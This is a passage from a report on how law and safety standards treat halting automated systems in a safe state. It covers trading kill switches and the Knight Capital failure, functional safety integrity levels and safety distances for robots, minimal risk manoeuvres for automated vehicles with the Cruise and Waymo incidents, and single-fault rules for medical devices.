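The option to cancel a subset is important because some orders reduce risk. For example, a firm that has promised to deliver shares next week may have orders in the market to buy them, and cancelling everything would remove that protection. The same regulation requires firms to test that their algorithms both continue to work in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary.

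Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a trading venue must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for example when the member asks because its own systems cannot do so. The AI Act has no equivalent outside backup for a deployer whose stop button fails.

The United States relies more on limits that apply before an order reaches the market. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that are plainly wrong, duplicated, or above preset credit or capital limits. The SEC first enforced the rule against a firm that had lost control of its own software.

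### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure of Knight's order router, SMARS. SMARS received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and filled each one by sending one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

The fault came from a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted shares bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. Without the count, Power Peg could not detect when a parent order was complete. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

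At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing the first warnings, which mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account but could not quickly trace them, because the account mixed trades from several sources. Knight's monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it, and its figures lagged in heavy trading.

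The technology team searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Rolling back is the standard remedy for a bad software update, but here the old version was the dangerous one.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, SMARS had turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. It eventually lost over $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

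The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting its SMARS router when it malfunctioned, and no instructions for staff on handling such an incident. The firm's capital limits, including a $2 million limit on the account with the growing positions, were not linked to anything that could block an order. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

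Knight had also received a warning the previous October. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery plan, a trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, partly by making it stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not ask whether its other systems needed similar protection.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so a human stop after five minutes might have prevented most of the damage. But at that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, too quickly for a person to enforce it. Knight needed an automatic block for the limit and clear instructions to disconnect the router if the block failed.

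The case also shows how a regulator can interpret open wording. According to the SEC's summary, Rule 15c3-5 does not explicitly require a kill switch, but the SEC read the general duty to manage risk as requiring "clear guidance" for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. An authority could read "as resilient as possible" in the AI Act the same way. The precedent is limited because Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court tested the interpretation. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013), which was small compared with its trading loss.

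### What remains after a halt

Knight was still in danger after SMARS stopped, because a completed trade is a contract that cancelling orders does not undo. Knight owned billions of dollars' worth of shares whose prices could fall, and it had to obtain billions more that it had sold without owning. Selling and buying everything at once would have pushed prices further against it, while waiting would have left it exposed to later price changes.

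The EU's kill function would have left Knight with the same problem, because it covers only unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders also doesn't prevent a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm has to switch the algorithm off too. For a trading firm, a safe state means that no unwanted orders are going out and that the remaining positions are small enough, or well enough hedged, for the firm to survive a bad day. Pressing the button stops the orders, but reducing or hedging the positions can take days of careful trading, which requires working systems and people who know what the firm holds.

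Other AI systems also have effects that last after they are stopped. If a recruiter stops the sorting program at noon, the applicants it wrongly rejected that morning are still rejected. Article 14 provides for the power to reverse outputs, but this helps only if the recruiter can find out which ones to reverse.

In one case, the AI Act specifies what must happen after a system is stopped. Police who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation, which they may sometimes request after starting. If a judge or other authority refuses, Article 26(10) requires the police to stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. Article 14(4)(e) has no comparable requirement for ordinary stops. A careful provider would still add a follow-up step, such as having the recruitment program list every decision since the fault began, so that the recruiter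 can reopen those applications before the deadline.

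## Safe states in functional safety standards

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term. Engineers who design protective electronics have worked with definitions of it for decades. Their field, *functional safety*, covers the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on a device working correctly, such as a detector that stops a robot arm. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles.

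### Safe does not mean off

IEC 61508 defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when it is safe. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, reproduces the standard's definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO 26262 similarly defines a safe state as an operating mode, after a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk", according to CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025).

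Neither ISO 26262 nor IEC 61508 mentions switching off in its definition of a safe state. The first edition of ISO 26262 gave three examples of a safe state: the intended operating mode, a degraded mode and a switched-off mode. A note in IEC 61508 adds that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. For example, a chemical reactor that would overheat without its cooling pump is in a safe state only while the pump runs.

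IEC 61508 applies the term "safe state" to the equipment, not to the computer that controls it. This supports the broader reading of Article 14, under which a halt must be safe for people, not just for the software. The Act doesn't refer to the standard, so a court could decide otherwise.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), does not explicitly use the concept of "fail-safe", but it permits fail-safe designs that meet its other requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the standard just by showing that a machine stops when it breaks.

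Two-legged robots need power to stand, so one that loses power when a worker comes close may fall on the worker. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), earlier research on falls tried to keep such robots upright or to limit the damage, not to certify a protective stop. One recent proposal uses a learned fallback to bring the robot to a condition of minimum risk. The robot would then depend on a learned program to reach its safe state, which is the kind of design functional safety standards handle worst.

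### Racing the fault

Designers start with a *hazard analysis*, a list of the ways the equipment could hurt someone and how serious each would be. For each serious hazard, they specify a *safety function*, which must bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. The function has to detect the problem and react before anyone gets hurt.

In the steering system with two electric motors, A and B, one hazard is that motor A pulls the car sideways at speed. The safety function detects the wrong force and stops motor A from applying any. Suppose that 100 milliseconds after the fault, the driver can no longer correct the car's path. ISO 26262 calls this period the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The safety function must detect the fault and react in less than that time.

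Suppose also that the control unit compares the commanded force with the measured force every 10 milliseconds, and that motor A needs 30 milliseconds to go slack. If the unit reacts after two mismatches in a row, detecting the fault and releasing the motor takes about 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough. But a single electrical disturbance might cause two mismatches, so the designers may want to wait for ten to avoid false alarms. The process would then take 130 milliseconds, and the car would already be out of control.

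Once motor A stops applying torque, the car steers with motor B alone. If B is strong and reliable enough for unlimited driving, the car has reached a safe state while still moving. If B is adequate only for a short time, because a second fault would leave no steering, the car is in what ISO 26262 calls *emergency operation*. This mode keeps people safe from the reaction to the fault until the car reaches a safe state, which in this case means it is parked. The designers must specify how long emergency operation can last without unreasonable risk. Automated cars can't rely on a driver to park them, so they need a planned minimal risk manoeuvre.

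The concept of emergency operation helps interpret the phrase "backup or fail-safe plans" in the AI Act. In a car, the backup motor makes a safe stop possible, so a provider may need both a backup plan and a fail-safe plan for the same failure.

### Integrity levels

A safety function can fail, and IEC 61508 limits how often this may happen. The standard defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), and a more serious risk requires a higher level. For functions that act no more than once a year, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability of failing when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

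| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The robot's detector may stop the arm many times a day, so the right-hand column applies. At SIL 2, a robot that runs day and night would have one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years on average. A manufacturer with 1,000 such robots should therefore expect between one and nine dangerous failures a year. Not all of these would injure someone, because a person also has to be within reach before anyone notices the failure.

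No one may claim a better figure for a single system than the lower limits for SIL 4. IEC describes these limits as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though simpler systems may do better.

Machine builders often use a related scale of performance levels, from a to e. The car industry has its own levels, from A to D, which depend on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

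All these scales count only dangerous failures, so a detector that stops the arm for every passing shadow could reach a high SIL even if the constant stops annoyed workers into taping over the camera. The standard does not define either stopping or continuing as inherently safer. For a ventilator, the hazard analysis would list the loss of breathing support as a dangerous failure, and the same scale would measure how reliably the machine keeps running.

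There is no SIL for a program that wrongly rejects job applicants, because IEC 61508 is mainly about physical safety and the environment.

### The price of a slow detector

A person walks towards the robot arm at 1.6 metres per second. The detector and the control system need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to brake. In those 0.3 seconds the person covers 0.48 metres. If the manufacturer switches to a larger image-recognition model that takes 0.2 seconds longer, the person covers another 0.32 metres, or 0.8 metres in total.

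The real safety distance is longer. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the minimum distance between the point where the sensor reacts and the danger. K is the person's speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking or 2 for a moving hand, and T is the total response time. D<sub>DS</sub> is how far a body part can get past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and worn brakes.

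If the detector recognises people by their torso, an outstretched arm may already be 0.85 metres ahead of the torso. With illustrative values of 0.85 metres for D<sub>DS</sub> and 0.1 metres for Z, the distance is 1.43 metres with the fast model and 1.75 metres with the slow one.

This still assumes that the danger stays in one place. If the arm can move towards the person, Pilz adds a term for its travel. For an arm that moves at constant speed until it brakes, this term is v₀T − (d/2)t<sub>m</sub>², where v₀ is the arm's speed, d its deceleration and t<sub>m</sub> the braking time. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes in 0.2 seconds travels 0.2 metres with the fast model and 0.4 with the slow one. The full distances are therefore 1.63 and 2.15 metres, so the slow model's extra 0.2 seconds of computing requires about half a metre more floor on every open side of the robot.

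ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard behind the formula, ends the response time when the machine achieves the "intended risk reduction", even if parts are still moving. The earlier term for response time, "overall system stopping performance", is now deprecated. The standard also covers robots that slow down or change course to keep their distance from a person. Degraded operation is a safety function here, because a slower arm needs less room to stop and so can keep working with someone nearby.

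ISO's formula does not cover people who run, jump or fall. The vision-based devices ISO lists use reference patterns or stereo images, and it does not list devices that use machine learning to recognize people. The formula also requires the maximum response time, and many AI systems take longer on some images than on others. According to Pilz, engineers who measure response time use the slowest of ten tries. If one response in a hundred is slow, a set of ten tries will include no slow responses about 90% of the time.

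A bigger problem is that T starts when the sensor reacts. If the detector checks ten images a second and misses a person in one of them, the person walks another 0.16 metres, which the designers can allow for. But a kneeling technician looks much the same from one image to the next, so the detector may miss the technician every time, and then no safety distance is enough.

### Why learned detectors fit badly

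IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, from *systematic failures*. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but an engineer can test thousands of relays and estimate how many will fail per hour. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, and the only remedy is to change the design or the way people make or use the product. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic.

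The detector's failure to recognize the technician is also systematic, because a detector with fixed settings produces the same output every time it receives the same image. Any failure rate for the detector depends on how often people kneel near the robot, so a rate measured in a car plant, where workers rarely kneel, may be worthless in a shipyard.

Ordinary software has the same difficulty. The IEC standard acknowledges that engineers generally can't quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it lets a manufacturer claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the development met all the standard's requirements. For software, a SIL therefore largely reflects how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it.

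Functional safety standards work only if their requirements suit the software. A programmer can specify that a robot arm must stop when a gate opens, and a colleague can trace that rule to a few lines of code. Developers train a person detector on examples because nobody can specify which combinations of pixels make a person. ISO/IEC lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of checking AI, along with limited test coverage and the difficulty of separating one behaviour from the rest. For example, retraining the detector on kneeling people may make it worse at recognising people on ladders.

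The timing rules also fit badly. The fault-tolerant time interval starts when a fault occurs, but the gap in the detector's training was there before the robot left the factory. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation.

Learned detectors can still be useful for safety. An ordinary laser scanner may stop the arm for a pallet as readily as for a person, whereas a camera with a good model can tell them apart. The case for certifying such detectors is that they could protect people where simpler sensors would cause constant stops.

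### Standards for AI in safety functions

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part, IEC 61508-3, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Voting on the final text of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new software part will include separate guidance on data-driven systems (IEC, 2026).

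The third edition takes its approach to AI from TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to establish the properties that safety requires, and such methods exist. For Class III, no known methods are enough. Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024), the Indian edition of the report, allows parts of one program to fall into different classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

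The report also grades how the AI is used. The robot's detector is at level A1, the most demanding, because it is part of a safety function and makes the decision itself. At that level, a Class II detector can qualify if it meets extra requirements, but a Class III detector has no accepted way to qualify. So the manufacturer will want to show that its detector is Class II, and will succeed only if an assessor finds the extra evidence convincing.

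A manufacturer can avoid much of this argument by moving the AI out of the safety function. A conventional laser scanner could stop the arm when anyone comes too close, while the AI camera watches a wider area and slows the arm earlier. If the camera misses the technician, the scanner still stops the arm. The Bureau of Indian Standards puts AI at the less demanding level C if it only provides extra risk reduction and its failure isn't critical, such as AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. This design is probably the best available today where a scanner can do the job, but it doesn't help in a crowded workshop where the scanner would keep stopping the arm.

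The 2025 draft of the new edition covers Class I, and Class II only in combination with the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. It does not cover Class III software, although IEC allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs it. This distinction matters to buyers reading advertisements, since a SIL 2 processor can run a detector that has no SIL.

TS 22440 is meant to turn TR 5469, which is only informative, into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the whole series as under development. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April. A new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore come out in 2027 with a reference to requirements that have not yet been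 published.

The car industry is further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which applies to AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 26262 and covers inadequate performance as well as faults. It requires an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough for its purpose. A robot manufacturer could borrow its methods, but the document doesn't apply to factory robots.

Some practitioners doubt that AI is nearly ready for use in safety functions. An engineer at the consultancy Gofore wrote in its *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) that it will be mature at about the time an app can reliably identify poisonous mushrooms.

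### What machinery law requires

Gofore points out that IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard under any EU directive, so following it doesn't give a presumption of conformity. The binding rules for the robot are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 (Machinery Regulation)* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027.

The safety requirements for control systems in Annex III of the regulation are much more concrete than Article 15(4) of the AI Act. Faults in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, and parts the machine is holding must not fall or fly out. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command.

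Under that last rule, the arm has to stop if the detector can no longer protect people, and the manufacturer can't choose to continue with weaker protection. The rule about falling parts limits how the arm may stop, since it must not drop a steel beam on someone. Where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from fully meeting an objective, the annex requires it only to come as close as possible. A manufacturer might invoke this allowance for the kneeling technician, but could hardly do so if a floor mat or a scanner would have solved the problem.

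The European Union also requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space and to be correctable at any time. A notified body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have such behaviour, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that learned everything before sale and has not changed since. Read literally, the term doesn't cover it, but exempting it would be odd because a technician is in the same danger either way.

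The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Commission has to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto. Under Article 3 of the Omnibus, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the AI Act's requirements must be "reflected" and the level of protection must be consistent with that Act. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, Eurogip expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

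The word "reflected" leaves the Commission some freedom over the wording. It could copy the sentence about "backup or fail-safe plans", or it could use the language of safety functions and safe states that machine builders already use, which would be clearer. Either way, its power is to add requirements, so the rule that protective devices must work or stop the machine should still apply. A manufacturer could not use the softer "may include" from Article 15(4) to avoid it.

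Until machinery has its own standards for the new AI requirements, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform to those requirements. For robustness, this presumption depends on prEN 18229-5, which is unfinished.

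## Automated vehicles and stops that create danger

The rule "when in doubt, stop" is harder to apply to road vehicles than to factory robots. A robot arm that stops unnecessarily delays production by a few minutes, but a car that stops unnecessarily in the middle lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle in the path of lorries travelling at 90 km/h.

The AI Act mostly leaves the test to vehicle law, because its high-risk requirements reach cars, like machinery, only through the sector's own rules.

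### The least bad place to stop

Vehicle engineers call the end state a *minimal risk condition* and the driving that leads to it a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the engineering association SAE, which defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. For example, a car might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake (the manoeuvre), then stand there with its hazard lights on (the condition).

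The "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" means only the lowest risk available at the time. If a car's steering starts to fail on a bridge without a shoulder, the best option may be to stop in the lane, which is still dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* therefore avoids the term "safe condition" and cites Stolte and colleagues, who do not consider a minimal risk condition a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted level. A car could reach the minimal risk condition that vehicle law requires without achieving the "halt in a safe state" described in Article 14 of the AI Act.

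The right manoeuvre depends on the road and on the reason for stopping. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* compares a car on a highway that has a minor sensor fault with a slow city shuttle whose forward lidar, a laser sensor, is damaged. The car can steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently. The shuttle might have to halt at once, because it is risky to keep moving when it cannot detect what is ahead, and a stationary shuttle in slow traffic endangers few people.

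### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. According to the United Nations, it has been in force since January 2021. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. A later version raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* gives January 2023 as its start date. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, and GlobalAutoRegs is a website that summarises their working papers.)

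When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over, a request the regulation calls a *transition demand*. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough that the car could stop in time. UNECE notes that the car must switch off any film or other distraction on its built-in screens as soon as the demand begins. The warnings must become more insistent within four seconds.

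If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand started, though it may begin immediately if the failure is severe. The car turns on its hazard lights at the start and slows down, normally in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. This is roughly half as hard as a car can brake in an emergency on a dry road, so drivers behind have more time to react. The manoeuvre ends at a standstill unless the driver takes over first, and the car may not drive off again by itself.

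At 60 km/h, the car covers about 170 metres in the ten seconds and another 35 while braking. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres and then another 160, so it travels more than half a kilometre between the first warning and stopping. The system has to keep driving all that way, usually after something has gone wrong, so the human fallback is useful only if the system is fail-operational for at least ten seconds.

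### Stopping without a driver

A driverless shuttle has nobody to hand control to. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU approval rules for such vehicles. It requires the system to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents it from driving or when the vehicle reaches the edge of its *operational design domain*, the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads or weather. After an accident, the system must "aim" to perform one.

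The list does not include doubt alone. If a fault doesn't significantly affect the driving, the system only has to "respond safely", which may mean continuing more slowly. This is harder for the manufacturer to implement than a rule to stop at every fault, because the system must assess how well it can still drive.

The European Commission's rules also require more than a simple stop in the lane. The vehicle must come to a standstill "in the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure", again aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. If its brakes or steering are damaged, it must plan the manoeuvre around what still works. It may leave its minimal risk condition only after an operator or its self-checks confirm that the cause is gone.

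The operator, on board or remote, may not drive the vehicle. After the manoeuvre, however, the operator can ask the system to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, so the drafters evidently expected some vehicles to stop in bad places.

Regulators have since addressed unnecessary stops too, which can block other cars, for example on a car park ramp. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, the first use for which the EU is lifting its cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. A brief positioning error that only makes a car appear to have left its permitted area is not grounds for a minimal risk condition, and the car can continue once it has confirmed where it is.

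### The worldwide rules of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185, the version for countries where the government approves vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

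The new rules use a different term, "mitigated risk condition". Late amendments, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), removed a leftover mention of "minimal risk manoeuvre" from a table. The new wording is more accurate, since no one can prove that a car chose the lowest possible risk. It may also be easier to satisfy, because almost any stop mitigates some risk.

According to the proposed official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The examples of where to stop include the lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot, which pose very different risks to the vehicles behind.

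In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed clarifying that a vehicle leaving its design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. But SAE pointed out, in a paper listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe location. It also doesn't require manufacturers to report a stop in one, or a near-miss during the stop. A regulator might therefore not learn that a car had stopped just after a blind bend, though it would learn of a failure to stop.

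According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the new UN regulations rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and reports from the road. If those reports leave out badly placed stops, the omission matters more than it would under older rules, because nobody can check that part of the safety case against experience. Consumer Reports (2026) asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require more context in incident reports, including whether the system had begun a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff were involved.

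### Cruise, 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled towards the side of the road with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

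Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and published its findings in January 2024. The taxi had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after that kind of collision. The system had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera still showed her legs.

Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its recall report to NHTSA, the company traced the defect to the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise told NHTSA that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the new software.

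California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that omitted the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

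Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door on a busy street, but the taxi did so based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened. It would have passed a test of the manoeuvre alone. A fail-safe plan with several possible responses depends on the system's ability to choose among them, and a collision is likely to damage or disrupt the sensors it needs to make that choice.

The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles don't clearly rule out what the Cruise taxi did. After an accident, the system must aim to stop the vehicle and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which, if done in that order, is close to the taxi's sequence. Self-checks or an operator must confirm a safe operational state before the vehicle resumes normal operation, but a check of brakes and software won't reveal a person under the car. The rules also give the protection of human life the highest priority,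 so an authority could still refuse to approve such a design. But they don't specify what the car should do when it is unsure what it hit.

The draft of the global rules had a clearer default, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, quotes as "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". The group objects that police may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States, which is a fair point about a car stranded across a fast road at night. The guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises describes one answer, an exception for a vehicle that has to move before anyone can verify the state of its driving system. Staying put still seems right as a default on city streets, because wrongly moving can kill someone, while the usual harm from wrongly staying is that the car blocks traffic for a while.

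### San Francisco in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, and some blocked the traffic behind them.

Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the account the company published three days later. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm its decision before it proceeded. The outage produced a surge of these requests, and the cars waited while the backlog grew. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

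As a simplified example, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and 20 remote workers can together answer 40 requests a minute. The fleet makes about 17 requests a minute, so cars rarely wait. Then the traffic signals fail, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 25 minutes, driving for five of them and standing still for the other 20. At any moment, about 800 of the 1,000 cars are stopped as a precaution and blocking a street.

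Asking for confirmation was a good safeguard for one uncertain car, and Waymo said it introduced the practice early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. The safeguard failed because all the cars became uncertain for the same reason and relied on the same few people. Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to adapt the confirmation procedure to the size of its fleet and to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

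The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said after the outage that it was looking into the stalled cars. Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to order a company to keep its driverless fleet out of an area, and the company must relay the order to its cars within two minutes. Legislators passed the law creating this power in 2024, before the outage. Such an order would keep more cars from entering a blacked-out district, but it would do little for a car already waiting in a junction for an answer.

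At the federal level, NHTSA began revising its guidance for automated driving on 31 July 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The revision may cover topics such as remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders. The comment period runs until July 2027, and the guidance will remain voluntary.

Vehicle approval can miss the danger of many vehicles stopping at once, because authorities approve a type of vehicle, not a fleet. The European Commission requires each driverless vehicle to adapt to the traffic around it, for example by not disrupting the flow, and the global rules prohibit unreasonable disruption. But the British guidance on that prohibition, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is about ordinary encounters such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn. An assessor could pass a car that disrupts traffic once a month without asking how many others would stop at the same time.

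The most relevant proposal so far is a British paper from October 2026 on remote support, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists. It suggests possible new requirements for how a driving system performs when expected remote help doesn't arrive. Such a rule would make the manufacturer decide in advance how long a car may wait and what it does next. At an unlit traffic light, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop, which California law requires human drivers to do, or park at the nearest kerb if it can't see well enough to cross.

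## Medical devices and the duty to keep essential functions working

A ventilator with a fault cannot safely stop, as a car can by parking, because the patient still needs to breathe. The EU's Medical Device Regulation therefore protects a device's function more directly than the AI Act does.

### One fault at a time

Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets the design requirements. Section 17.1 covers devices that contain software and software that is itself a device. It requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the "consequent risks or impairment of performance" from a "single fault condition". Section 18.1 sets nearly the same requirement for powered devices other than implants, but it covers only the risks, not impairment of performance.

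Section 17.1 covers impaired performance as well as risk. Suppose a ventilator's control program freezes and the machine falls back to a fixed setting that keeps the patient safe but makes breathing uncomfortable. The remaining risk is small, but the ventilator performs worse than it should, so section 17.1 requires the manufacturer to look for a better backup, such as a second processor that takes over within a few seconds.

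It is more natural to read "or" as covering whichever problem the fault causes, or both, than as letting the manufacturer choose which one to reduce. The second reading would let a company leave a serious risk in place because its device kept performing, which makes little sense in a list of safety requirements. Under Annex I, reducing risks "as far as possible" must also not worsen the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. A manufacturer therefore can't shut a device down because of a fault if losing the treatment would harm patients more than the fault would.

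The regulation doesn't define "single fault condition." IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, describes it as a condition in which one means of reducing a risk is defective or one abnormal condition is present. Designers assume that one thing has gone wrong and check that the patient is still safe.

Planning for one fault is reasonable only if someone will notice it before a second one occurs. A ventilator with a backup battery can keep running through a power cut, but not if the battery has died without anyone knowing. Under the EU regulation, if a patient's safety depends on an internal power supply, the device must show the state of that supply and warn when it is running low. If the patient's safety depends on an external supply, the device must have an alarm that signals any power failure.

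Like the robot's detector, a learned ventilator program can go wrong even when nothing has broken, and the manufacturer could then argue that there is no fault condition. The first sentence of section 17.1 would still apply because it requires reliability and performance in line with the intended use. But an assessor who wants to know how the device limits the damage would do better to treat any dangerous output as a fault, whatever its cause.

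### Essential performance

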